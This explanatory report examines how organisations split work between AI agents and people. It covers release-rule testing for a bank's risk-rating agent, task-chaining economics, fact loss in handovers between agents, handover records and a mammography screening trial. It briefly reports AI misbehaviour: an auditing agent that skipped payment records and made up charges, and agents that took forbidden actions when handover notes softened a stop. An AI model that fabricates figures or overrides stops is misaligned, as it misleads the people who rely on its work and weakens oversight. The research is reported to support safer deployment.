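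At most about one in eight of the experts' evaluations concerned the rule that the search chose, because answers rarely reached a perfect score. As *READY or Not* recommends, an organisation could instead pick a promising rule from a small sample and test only that rule on new tasks. If that rule's true error rate were 1.2%, a test of 181 outputs would approve it about 93% of the time, at the stricter 95% confidence. Collecting those outputs would take about 720 pilot tasks, because only a quarter of the tasks produce one. The organisation would lose the advantage of testing only one rule if it picked the wrong one from the small sample.

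On 1,676 especially hard questions, 800 evaluations were not enough to approve any rule at a 5% tolerance, although the perfect-score rule had an error rate of only 1.48% in the calibration data. With a 10% tolerance, that rule was approved in 22 of the 30 calibrations, and the average automation rate was 10.63%. The number of evaluations needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap between a rule's true error rate and the tolerance, so a more accurate agent needs fewer. In simulations with a 10% tolerance, a gap of five points required 600 evaluations and a gap of one point required 16,300.

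In the case study, Cho and Sun took the labels from the benchmark's answer key instead of having experts grade answers. They corrected the key with the help of an AI coding tool and removed 377 questions whose answers they could not establish reliably. A bank can't leave out its ambiguous files, and its analysts may disagree about them.

The error rate is also an average over all released answers. If 90% of the bank's released ratings are for domestic companies and have a 0.5% error rate, and 10% are for foreign-owned companies and have a 20% error rate, the overall rate is 2.45%. The rule would meet the 5% tolerance, but the bank would need to test the ratings of foreign-owned companies separately or automatically refer those companies to an analyst.

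### Using the method on a single step

Cho and Sun's labels apply to finished answers, so a bank that wants to use the method for risk rating needs labels for that step. An analyst should decide whether, under the bank's rules, the rating follows from the record the agent received. She should also mark the output wrong if the agent skipped a mandatory check. Labels based on the final decision would hide some errors, because the bank might rightly accept a customer whom the agent had rated medium risk when the correct rating was low.

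The bank could use the agent's own confidence as the score instead of a second model's output, since the test does not treat the score as a probability. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking cases even though it was too high. If the confidence ranks the bank's files badly, probably no rule will pass the test, and the analyst will keep all the ratings.

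The step also needs stable inputs. Earlier steps leave about 8% of the bank's files with a faulty record. If the verifier can't recognise those files and the bank counts their ratings as wrong, no release rule can meet a 5% tolerance. The bank should therefore settle who does the earlier steps before it tests risk rating. If it later gives document extraction to a person or a different agent, it has to repeat the risk-rating test, because the risk-rating agent will receive different records.

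If the bank uses the method on several steps, it has to divide the error tolerance among them. With a 5% tolerance at each of five steps, as many as a quarter of the files could contain a released error. A 1% tolerance at each step would limit the total to 5%, but each step would then need 299 error-free outputs, or 459 for 95% confidence in all five results together. The bank can also divide the tolerance unequally. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) studied systems that pass a question through a series of language models, and found that dividing the tolerance according to cost raised accuracy per unit of cost by 10.6–46.7% compared with dividing it equally.

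Finally, the bank has to recalibrate the release rule after every model update, just as it repeats its other step tests. Even a new prompt can invalidate a threshold. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold set for a 10% error risk led to a 20.3% risk after the researchers changed the prompt to ask for reasoning. Recalibrating on the new prompt with a few hundred labelled examples lowered the risk to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions. Updating the verifier can cause the same problem, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) proposes scoring a fixed set of cases with the new version before deploying it.

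After an update, the bank can run the new agent in parallel with the analyst to get labels for the new test with little extra work. If the bank keeps a single rule, 59 correct outputs would again be enough for a 5% tolerance. Between updates, analysts should grade a random sample of the released ratings, because the bank's customers may change and a supplier may alter a model without telling anyone.

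## When returning a step to a person costs more than it saves

An organisation can use a tested release rule to decide how much of one step to leave with its agent, but it then decides each step separately. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton, Immorlica, Lucier and Shahidi, of MIT, Yale and Microsoft, show that this can produce an expensive workflow even when every measurement is right. Giving one step back to a person splits a run of AI steps in two, and someone then has to check the AI's work in both parts. The extra checking can cost more than the person saves by doing the step well.

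### Manual, augmented and automated steps

In their model, a workflow is a fixed sequence of steps, and the employer wants to use as little of its workers' time as possible. A step is manual if a person does it without AI, augmented if the AI does it and a person checks the output, and automated if the AI does it and passes the output unchecked to another AI step. A chain of AI steps therefore ends with an augmented step, and all its earlier steps are automated.

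For example, a data scientist might define a business question, find the data, build the analysis, write a report and present it. She could define the question herself, have an AI do the next three steps, and check only the report before she presents it.

One check is enough in the model because she either accepts the whole run or repeats it. If the report is wrong, it makes no difference whether the fault lies in the data, the analysis or the writing. Adding a step to the front of the chain doesn't make the check any longer, but it makes each attempt less likely to succeed. The expected human time for a chain of n steps is:

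time = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here t is the time a person needs to set up one attempt and check the output of the last step, and each q is the AI's success rate at one step. The denominator is the product of these rates, calculated the same way as the bank's success rate for a whole file. Dividing by it accounts for repeated attempts, since a chain that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average.

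### A weak step between two strong ones

Suppose an office worker produces a weekly report on customer complaints. She needs 10 minutes to collect the complaints, 6 to sort them by cause and 10 to write a summary. An AI agent can do one of these steps or several in a row, and each attempt takes 4 minutes of her time, including checking the result. The agent succeeds 95% of the time at collecting, 60% at sorting and 95% at writing.

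Giving the agent all three steps takes the least time, even though the worker should do the sorting if each step is judged separately. She can sort in 6 minutes, while the agent would need an average of 6.7 minutes of her time. Collecting and writing take about 4.2 minutes each with the agent, instead of 10.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Worker's time |
|---|---|---|
| The worker does everything | 10 + 6 + 10 | 26 minutes |
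| The worker sorts; the agent collects and writes, with a check after each | 4/0.95 + 6 + 4/0.95 | 14.4 minutes |
| The agent collects, with a check, then sorts and writes in one chain | 4/0.95 + 4/(0.60 × 0.95) | 11.2 minutes |
| The agent does all three steps in one chain | 4/(0.95 × 0.60 × 0.95) | 7.4 minutes |

The full chain fails on 46% of attempts, but each failure adds only 4 minutes. The agent takes 4.2 minutes to write the summary. Letting it sort the complaints as well adds 2.8 minutes of retries, less than half the time the worker would need to sort them. Letting it collect them too adds only 0.4 minutes, because nobody checks the collected complaints separately.

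The agent would need a 67% success rate to justify delegating the sorting step to it alone, but only about 31% when sorting is part of the chain. At that lower rate, the chain takes 14.4 minutes, the same as when the worker sorts. Below it, the worker should do the sorting.

At a rate of 35%, the agent should do the sorting only because it also does the steps before and after. A chain of just sorting and writing would take 12.0 minutes, compared with 10.2 if the worker sorted and then checked the agent's summary. But when the chain also includes collecting, the whole report takes 12.7 minutes instead of 14.4.

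Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example with three steps. A person needs 25, 6 and 8 units of time to do them. Each AI attempt takes 25, 3.5 and 4 units of human time and succeeds 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If each step goes to whichever worker requires less human time, a person does the first two, the AI does the third, and the total is 35.4 units. If the AI does all three as one chain, the total is 15.6, even though it fails the middle step 70% of the time. They prove that however large a person's advantage at a step, there are neighbouring steps that would make giving it to the AI save human time.

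The proof covers only a step and its two neighbours, but an organisation can calculate the best arrangement of a whole workflow. The bank's customer check has five steps, which allow 89 arrangements but only 15 possible chains, counting a single augmented step as a chain. A program can find the cheapest way to complete the first step, then the first two, and so on, reusing each result in the next calculation.

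In the complaints example, the same worker sorts and checks. If a specialist took over the sorting, the office would also pay for the handover. Demirer and colleagues include this cost in a second version of the model, in which each worker's pay depends on all the skills the job requires. In one example with three tasks, three specialists cost 9 units if handovers take no time and 18.5 if they do. Giving the first two tasks to one worker then lowers the cost to 18, even though the employer pays for both skills the whole time.

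### Scattered steps

The order of the steps also affects what an organisation can save. Demirer and colleagues compare two workflows made of the same four steps. For each of the two steps that suit AI fairly well, a person needs 8 units of time, an AI attempt takes 6, and 70% of attempts succeed. For each of the other two, a person needs 6 units, an AI attempt takes 3.5, and only 30% succeed. If the two kinds alternate, a person should do everything, which takes 28 units. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, AI can do both in one chain, and the total falls to about 24.

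A workflow is fragmented if the steps that suit AI are scattered through it. The researchers' fragmentation index estimates the cost of the best arrangement without requiring anyone to find that arrangement. In a simple version, every check takes one unit of time and no step takes a person less than that. The order then affects the index only through the products of neighbouring success rates:

q₁q₂ + q₂q₃ + … + qₙ₋₁qₙ

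A higher sum means a lower index and a lower-cost workflow. Success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 give a sum of 1.17. Reordering them as 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3 reduces the sum to 0.81. The index is only a rough guide, because in this version it can range from 0.25 to 1.25 times the true minimum cost.

Chaining also makes the savings from better AI arrive in jumps. In a two-step example from the same paper, one step is easy for AI and the other is much harder. Raising the success rate on the easy step from 90% to 92%, with a matching improvement on the hard one, saves about 1% of the worker's time. Going from 93% to 95% saves about 23%, because chaining the two steps takes the least worker time from roughly 92% upwards. The bank should therefore recalculate the whole arrangement when it repeats its tests after a model update, since a small improvement at one step can change who should do the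 next.

### Do AI steps cluster in real work?

Demirer and colleagues looked for these patterns in two datasets. The first is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of roughly 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. They added human ratings of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, and records of which tasks people had used Anthropic's Claude for. O*NET does not put tasks in order, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, for the most reasonable order in each occupation. The second is a catalogue of business processes from APQC, an American productivity organisation, whose working groups recorded the order of the steps. It supplied 13,482 steps, arranged in 525 groups.

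| Prediction | O*NET occupations | APQC processes |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than random reordering produces | Average run of 1.16 steps, against 1.09 in random order |
| People use AI more for a step if they use it for the step before or after | 11 points more likely, or 5–6 points after adjusting for occupation group | Too few comparable steps to test |
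| People use AI less where suitable steps are scattered | No detectable effect | AI use lower by 0.26–0.35 standard deviations for each standard deviation of fragmentation |

The runs average only 1.45 steps, so more than half of them are a single step, which is barely a chain. The Claude records also classify conversations by task, so they don't show whether a worker fed one output into the next step without reading it. For that reason, the researchers count augmented and automated tasks together as AI work. When they repeated the neighbour test on tasks classed as automated, the effects were smaller and often not statistically significant.

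Relying on GPT-5-mini to order the tasks is a further weakness. The model may place tasks on similar subjects next to each other, and AI may suit both because they are similar, so clusters of AI-suited tasks could appear that don't exist in anyone's working day. To test the ordering, the researchers shuffled 345 of APQC's processes and asked the model to restore them. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right direction, when guessing would give 50%, and recovered the complete order in 24% of processes. On records of 215,715 real cases, such as traffic fines and hospital visits, it put 79% of all pairs of activities in the right direction. In one set of travel claims it did no better than chance, partly because it treated "Request Payment" as the employee's opening request when it was nearly the last step.

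Ten other prompts led to similar results for all three predictions. But the clustering result depends on which steps are neighbours, and getting the direction of a pair right does not establish that the two steps are neighbours.

The APQC data avoid this problem because people supplied the order. But the researchers had to give each step the AI label of the O*NET task with the most similar wording. Only 15% of steps matched closely enough, and just 4% counted as done with AI. Neighbouring steps with similar wording may match the same task and receive the same label, which would also create runs. The fragmentation effect kept its sign at all eleven matching thresholds the researchers tried, but its size ranged from 0.11 to 0.63 standard deviations.

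Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects. The results fit the model, but also the simpler explanation that neighbouring steps tend to resemble each other. The case for chaining therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic, and an organisation has to check whether the arithmetic's assumptions hold for its own work.

### What the final check has to catch

The formula assumes that the final check catches every error, no matter which step introduced it. In the complaints example, the worker reads a summary. If the agent filed 30 delivery complaints under "product quality", the summary may be wrong even though it is clear and consistent, and she would have to go back to the complaints to find the mistake.

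Suppose she overlooks one bad result in five. She then accepts 63% of attempts instead of 54%, and the chain seems even faster, at 6.3 minutes. But about 14% of the reports she accepts are wrong. If she did the sorting herself without error and checked the other two steps with the same alertness, about 2% would be wrong. The chain saves her 8 minutes per report but adds about 12 wrong reports in every 100, so it is worth using only if a wrong report does less harm than losing about 65 minutes of her time. A misleading summary of complaints might do less harm than that, but accepting a sanctioned customer would do the bank far more.

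She could check more thoroughly, but that would use up the time saved. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains may take longer to check, but argue that chaining still helps if the extra time per step is small. In this example, even 2 extra minutes on each of the two earlier steps is too much, because an attempt then takes 8 minutes and the chain takes 14.8, slightly longer than when she sorts the complaints herself.

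The same difficulty affects the researchers' three-step example. Checking the AI's work on the first step alone takes 25 units of time, as long as doing the step by hand. The chain replaces that check with a 4-unit check of the last step. This is reasonable if errors in the first step are obvious in the final result, as when a program with a faulty component fails to run, but not if the first step is reading scanned bills and the agent can invent the figures.

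Software can check some intermediate outputs without using anyone's time. For instance, the office could have software confirm that the number of sorted complaints equals the number collected. This would catch a lost complaint but not a misfiled one.

### When the chain has to run again

The formula also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm and that the next one has the same chance of success. But an agent may fail on the same unusual complaints every time, and the worker could keep repeating the chain without success. She can avoid this by giving the agent one attempt. If it fails, she sorts the complaints herself and the agent does the other two steps separately. The expected time is then 4 + 0.46 × 14.4, or about 10.6 minutes, even if the agent would never have sorted those complaints correctly. This is still less than 14.4 minutes.

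Repeated attempts also make a bad result more likely to pass the check, as happened with Cho and Sun's AI verifier. A human checker may be harder to mislead, but she has the same incentive to accept the fourth version of a report after rejecting the first three.

Some steps also have effects that another attempt can't undo. If the agent sends an apology to each customer while it collects the complaints, three attempts will send each customer three apologies. An organisation should place messages, payments and other irreversible actions after the final check, which limits how much of a workflow one chain can cover. The researchers also assume each run of the AI is free, as it might be under a fixed subscription. A company that pays for each run should add that price to t.

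### Steps that must have a person

A law, a contract or an internal policy may require a person at a particular step, regardless of the formula's result. Requiring a person to sort the complaints would add about 7 minutes per report for the office. That figure can help in deciding whether to keep an internal rule, though it leaves out the errors the person would prevent.

If the steps can be reordered, an organisation can save time by moving the reserved step to the end. The agent could then do the other two steps in one chain, which would cut the total from 14.4 minutes to 10.4. The office can't do this because its summary depends on the sorting, but a bank could collect and screen all of a customer's documents before an analyst makes any judgement.

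*The Orchestration Gap* (2026) proposes a design for this kind of workflow in which human gates stop decisions that need authorisation and every output carries an audit trail. The gates would set the maximum length of each chain. A manager who has seen only the end of a chain needs the audit trail to account for what happened in the middle.

### One weak step that spoils the whole

In the chaining model, a weak step adds time, because the AI tries again when the final check catches the failure. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study work in which weakness at one step lowers the quality of the finished product. The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, and is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is only mostly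 on the beat and so is no use to a band, however well the others play.

The economists Gans and Goldfarb show that giving every weak AI step back to a person can be a mistake here too. In their model, the qualities of the tasks multiply together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks. When a machine takes one of them, she has more time for the rest, an effect they call the focus mechanism.

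Suppose a worker has six hours for three tasks, and each hour she spends on a task adds 25 percentage points to its quality, up to 100%. If she spends two hours on each, every task reaches 50%, and overall quality is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If a machine takes over one task and reaches only 40%, she can spend three hours on each of the others, which raises them to 75% and overall quality to 22.5%. Returning the task to her would then cut overall quality by almost half, even though she does it better than the machine. Giving a second task to an equally poor machine would also lower overall quality, to 16%, because she needs only four of her six hours to bring the remaining task to 100%.

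An organisation that returns a step to a person should therefore count what she will do less well. If the bank's analyst takes back all the risk ratings, she has less time for the difficult files that the agent escalates. The focus mechanism helps only if the person spends the time she gains on her remaining steps. If the bank instead employs fewer analysts, the quality of those steps may not improve.

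Both models imply that organisations should compare whole arrangements, because giving one step to AI changes the value of giving it another. For this reason, Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, expects firms to adopt packages of tools instead of automating one task at a time. In a related model, Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task can make a person better at connected tasks. Automating the first few tasks in such a group may achieve little, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. For example, an analyst who reads customers' documents herself may rate their risk more accurately. If so, giving document extraction to an agent could make the bank's risk ratings less accurate, even if the agent extracts the data perfectly.

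## What is lost when work changes hands: bank customer checks

An analyst who rates a customer's risk without reading the documents depends on what the agent that read them passes on. The product of the step rates ignores this. In the bank's five-step check, moving risk rating to an analyst raised the expected share of sound files from about 72% to 85%, but it also added two handovers, one from the agent to the analyst and one back. If each handover spoils a share h of the files, the success rate becomes:

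P = 0.85 × (1 − h)²

At h = 8%, P is back at 72% and the whole gain is lost, even though the agent and the analyst do their own steps as well as before.

### One agent, a pipeline and a coordinator

Bowen Li and Guojun Wang looked for such losses with Fiducia-bench, a set of 100 simulated bank cases that they describe in *Governance at the Boundary*. The cases are variants of five scenarios about customer identity and money laundering. An AI model questions a scripted customer, looks up records and acts on the account under ten written rules. The rules fix when it must escalate, however confident it is. Li and Wang ran the cases in three arrangements:

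- A single agent handles the whole case.
- In a pipeline, an intake agent talks to the customer, a research agent investigates and a third agent decides. Each later agent sees only the previous one's summary.
- A coordinator gives assignments to helper agents with limited tools and sees only their written reports.

The instructions warned agents in the pipeline and the coordinator's helpers that the next agent would receive only what they wrote. The main comparison covers 596 of the 626 runs. The other 30 compared agents that had the rules in their instructions with agents that had to look them up, and showed no systematic difference.

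### Following one fact to the decision

In one scenario, the agents have to discover a hidden owner, screen that owner and escalate the case. Small details matter: in some variants, lowering a holding company's stake from 26% to 24% reverses the correct action. In the pipeline, a failure might run like this:

1. The customer tells the intake agent that a holding company owns 26% of the business.
2. The intake agent writes that the founder is the majority shareholder, which is true, and leaves out the holding company.
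3. The research agent can't see the conversation or question the customer. It screens the founder and finds nothing.
4. The decision agent reads a clean report and approves the account.

Both summaries are accurate, and the last two agents act reasonably on the information they have. Li and Wang call this loss "fact attenuation." It occurs when an agent discovers a fact that matters under the rules, but the words that identify the fact are missing from at least one summary on the way to the agent that must act on it.

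attenuation rate = discovered facts lost in handovers / all discovered facts

A fact that no agent discovers does not count. For scenarios in which the fact had to cross two handovers once the work was divided, the rates were:

| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Coordinator and helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (weaker) | 0 of 16 (0%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini (stronger) | 0 of 27 (0%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

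The single agent's loss rates are zero by definition, because it has no handover. For the weaker model, the 95% Wilson intervals run from 33% to 77% for the pipeline and from 66% to 94% for the coordinator. Dividing the work clearly lost facts, but the intervals overlap, so the coordinator may not be worse than the pipeline. The intervals are probably also too narrow, since all 26 of the coordinator's facts for the weaker model come from two scenarios. Each of the stronger model's rates is based on one lost fact. A test that looks for particular words may also count a paraphrased fact as lost.

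With the weaker model, the coordinator's team discovered 26 of these facts and the single agent discovered 16, but only 4 of the team's 26 remained after the handovers. With the stronger model, the team discovered fewer than the single agent, so using a coordinator does not reliably uncover more facts.

### Lost warnings and lost explanations

The fact is a warning in the hidden-owner scenario, but in another it is a reason not to escalate. In that second scenario, the customer's name matches that of a politically exposed person, someone whose public position obliges a bank to check more closely. The two people's dates of birth and nationalities differ, so the rules forbid escalation.

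With the weaker model and a coordinator, the handovers lost the warning in 8 of the 10 runs where it had been found, so nobody screened the owner and the bank escalated too little. The handovers also lost the exonerating details in 14 of 16 runs, so a match appeared unresolved and the bank escalated too much.

Telling the decision agent to be more cautious would therefore reduce missed escalations but increase needless ones. A bank that monitored only its total number of escalations might notice neither error, because the two can cancel out. As with the invented owners, the bank's records would also point to the wrong step, because the decision agent breaks the rule but an earlier agent left out the fact.

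The evidence that dividing the work lowers final compliance is much weaker. Only 8 of the 596 runs completed the task with correct escalation and no critical violation, and 281 stopped before they finished. The single agent also failed almost every time. Li and Wang therefore show where facts disappear, but not how many more files a divided workflow would get wrong. They also did not test whether better handover instructions would help.

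### Do newer models lose less?

Models more capable than GPT-4.1-mini also do worse when work changes hands. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) found a loss in all six models tested, including GPT-6 Astra. The models played 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either one agent played eight rounds with full memory, or eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters, which was long enough to state all the rules. In rounds five to eight, GPT-6.1 Sol reached the goal 74% of the time with full memory and 57% of the time when agents relied on notes.

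Further tests separated the causes. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores, out of 5, in the ten games where it lost most:

| What the next player has | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note based on the record of every earlier round | 3.47 |
| The full record, with no note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every round | 4.24 |

Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries, and none came from changing the player. Choosing the ten worst games exaggerates the effect, but across all 56 games, access to the full record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost. Asking the writer to mark what it had verified, or to keep a list of open questions, made little difference.

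The strongest models lost almost nothing in games they worked out within two rounds, and more in games that took longer. Liu attributes this to writers leaving out observations whose importance they do not yet see. At the bank, an intake agent might omit a recent change of address that looks suspicious only in light of something the research agent finds later. Telling the intake agent to list the important facts would not reliably prevent this, so the next worker needs access to the file as well as the summary.

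Tests on more ordinary work gave similar results. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had six models continue 739 unfinished tasks, such as changing an order after another agent had already updated the address. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 44.7% of tasks when it received only the last part of the transcript, 52.1% with a structured record of the same length, and 57.9% with the full history. All six models met every requirement most often with the full history.

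### Handovers between agents and people

All these handovers are between AI systems, so applying the rates to a bank analyst is an inference. The rates may differ for an analyst, who can telephone the customer or recognise that a file looks incomplete.

Hospitals provide more direct evidence, at least for AI notes that people read. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. Reviewers who did not know who or what had written each summary found GPT-4o's as accurate as the physicians' but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of GPT-4o's. Twenty of the AI summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Ten of these lacked part of the clinical course, and nine lacked part of the plan for further care. The reviewers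 did not have the patients' full records, so they may have missed other omissions.

An older study, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), compared AI and physicians' notes for patients moving from emergency departments to hospital wards. Physicians judged that gaps in the AI's notes could lead to a serious safety event in 13 of 150 ratings (8.7%), compared with none for physicians' notes. But in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), GPT-4 omitted important information less often than clinicians did when summarising simulated patient records.

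People also lose information when they hand over work to each other. *Standardised proformas improve patient handover* reports that a structured form raised the share of data doctors passed on between trauma shifts from 73% to 93%. *Nursing handovers as resilient points of care* (Drach-Zahavy and Hadid, 2015) examined 200 handovers between nurses and found fewer treatment errors where the incoming team asked questions. That is a correlation, but it supports letting the receiver question the sender, which the research agent in the pipeline could not do.

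The hospital comparisons measure the notes but not what the next clinician did with them. They also don't cover cases where a person hands work back to an agent.

### Taking over a run that has already gone wrong

A handover can also pass on an error that nobody has noticed. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that skipped seven real payment records while auditing subscriptions and made up the charges. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in a saved memo and a draft post. Correcting the post would not have repaired the memo or recovered the true charges.

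Hu and colleagues collected 619 failed runs by six models and stopped each one at up to six points, from the moment of the error to 25 steps later, which produced 2,250 faulty states. In the main test, each model resumed its own failed run, so the results measure the value of information about the error, not the effect of bringing in a new worker. The researchers restored each state three times and changed only what they told the model.

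| What the model knew | Recovered, all six models | Recovered, three strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the error | 102 of 2,250 (4.5%) | 69 of 383 (18.0%) |
| An earlier error existed | 145 (6.4%) | 93 (24.3%) |
| Where the error was and what type | 226 (10.0%) | 141 (36.8%) |

If a completed task is worth $100, a check that only tells one of the three strongest models that an error exists is worth about $6 per faulty run. A check that identifies the faulty step is worth about $19, or about three times as much.

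Telling a model where the error is helps because the model is then more likely to return to the right place. When the error was in a different application from the current one, models returned to that application in 33% of runs when told nothing, 39% when given a general warning, and 93% when told the location. But only about one in ten of the runs that returned there recovered, regardless of what the model had been told. Repairing an error's consequences is a separate problem from finding it, and even when told the location, the three strongest models failed in most runs.

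The recovery rates are probably lower than an organisation would see with ordinary mistakes, because Hu and colleagues used only tasks that a model had failed in all three attempts. In a smaller test with a new worker, a model specially trained in recovery took over 175 of Kimi-K3's faulty states without any hint and repaired 26, compared with 21 for Kimi-K3 itself. That difference is too small to show that a new worker does better.

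### What a handover record should contain

These results suggest a short structured record, attached to the complete file. For the hidden owner, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that require or forbid an action | A holding company owns 26%, according to the share register | The worker who found the fact |
| Open stops | Do not open the account until someone has screened the holding company; only a compliance analyst may lift the stop; request the missing papers meanwhile | The worker who found the problem |
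| Limits on use | Only compliance staff may see the screening result | The worker, from a fixed list |
| Completed actions | The bank has already asked the customer for the share register | Software |
| Known errors and doubts | Extraction failed on page 2 of the ownership chart | Software or a reviewer |
| Full history | The documents, the conversation and the log | Software |

The stop needs its own entry because a summary can mention a missing approval as if it were a formality. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 64 handover notes, most of which had weakened a stop in this way. The agents chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. That rate fell to zero when the notes restored the stop, the condition for lifting it, the person responsible and a safe alternative. When they restored everything except the label that marked the stop, the rate was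 7.0%. The tasks were artificial, and the agents had instructions to obey explicit stops and treat mere caveats as optional, so a clear label was bound to work well.

Restrictions on how information may be used also disappear easily. In *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), limiting summaries to 25 words removed many restrictions on who could see a fact but left most of the facts. A separate field listing the permitted readers prevented every leak in 48 tests. When the field listed the wrong readers, 44 of the 48 tests produced leaks, so the field helps only if someone checks its contents.

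A good record also saves work. In *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026), agents took over unfinished software tasks with either the files alone or the files plus some account of earlier work. The account cut the median number of steps by 20–59%, while the share of tasks solved rose by only 1–15 percentage points. Software filled in some fields of the structured notes, such as the changed files and the last test run. The new agent also had instructions to treat the notes as evidence to verify.

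The log, like other evidence of compliance, should come from the bank's systems, not the agent. In Fiducia-bench, the software records every tool call, its inputs, a digest of the result and the agent that made the call. To check a rule, it replays the calls on a fresh copy of the records, so the rule applies to the records as they stood at the time. Otherwise, an approval could look like a breach if the customer was added to a sanctions list a week later. For human steps, the log covers only work done through the bank's software, so an analyst who phones a customer has to log the call herself.

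The bank can test its handovers by planting known facts in trial files and checking whether they reach the person or agent who decides. It should plant as many facts that clear the customer as warnings, so that a decision-maker who escalates everything does not pass. Under the earlier rule for error-free samples, 59 independent trials without a loss would be enough for a 5% limit on lost facts.

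## Breast-cancer screening: replacing one of two human readings

A bank that plants facts in a trial file knows the right decision in advance, but radiologists who read mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, may wait a year or two to learn that they missed a cancer, because it comes to light only when it causes symptoms or shows up at the next screening. Researchers have nevertheless tested changes to how mammograms are read on more than half a million women in Sweden and Germany. In the Swedish trial, software made most of the second human readings unnecessary, so work moved from people to software, the opposite direction from the bank's risk ratings. The software in both countries is an image classifier that scores each examination, not an agent.

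### The standard workflow

European screening programmes invite healthy women for mammograms at regular intervals, and the images usually go through four steps:

1. A radiographer takes the images, normally two of each breast.
2. Two radiologists read them independently.
3. If a reader finds something suspicious or hard to judge, radiologists discuss the case at a consensus meeting.
4. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy.

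The second radiologist is there to find cancers the first one overlooks, but two readers still miss many. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. The second reading also uses a lot of scarce labour on healthy women, because screening finds cancer in only about five or six of every thousand women screened.

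### Sweden's randomised trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the examinations that need a second reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.

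| Risk score | Human readings | Help for the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
| Highest 1% | Two | The same, plus an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding is an obvious false alarm |

The radiologists saw the score from the start but had instructions to turn on the marks only after they had read the images themselves. Hernström and colleagues showed them the score because they expected it to make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk images or overlook cancers on high-risk ones.

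7.2% of examinations scored 10. Another 0.7% received no score, mostly because of software failures, and went back to standard reading. About 92% of the women in the AI group therefore had their examinations read by one radiologist instead of two.

The table combines the screening results from Hernström and colleagues with the follow-up by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years if the woman has no further round.

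| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings, and screening in that group found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%). Recalls were 8% higher, which could be due to chance, and only seven more women had a false alarm. The workload figure is based on the number of readings, not how long they took, so the percentage of time saved could be larger or smaller.

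These results depended on radiologists overruling the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women with the highest scores, despite the instruction. Had they recalled the other 400, total recalls would have risen by more than a third.

MASAI changed several things at once, including the number of readers, the AI's scores and marks, and the recall instruction. It compared mostly single reading with AI against double reading without AI, so it does not measure how much a second radiologist would add when the first already has AI. Two radiologists with AI might find even more cancers. The trial also used one AI system, one maker's X-ray machines and 16 mostly experienced radiologists, in a country with a low recall rate.

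### Why detection was not enough

Removing a reader risks missing more cancers. Detection rates don't show how many are missed, because they count only the cancers found, and women whose mammograms look normal don't get biopsies. A higher detection rate can also include cancers that would never have caused harm. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment.

Interval cancers are a more direct test because they include the cancers that the readers missed. They also matter more to patients, since they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake, however. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* points out that dense tissue can hide a tumour and that some cancers develop between rounds. Random assignment should make such cancers about equally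 common in both groups, so they should not bias the comparison.

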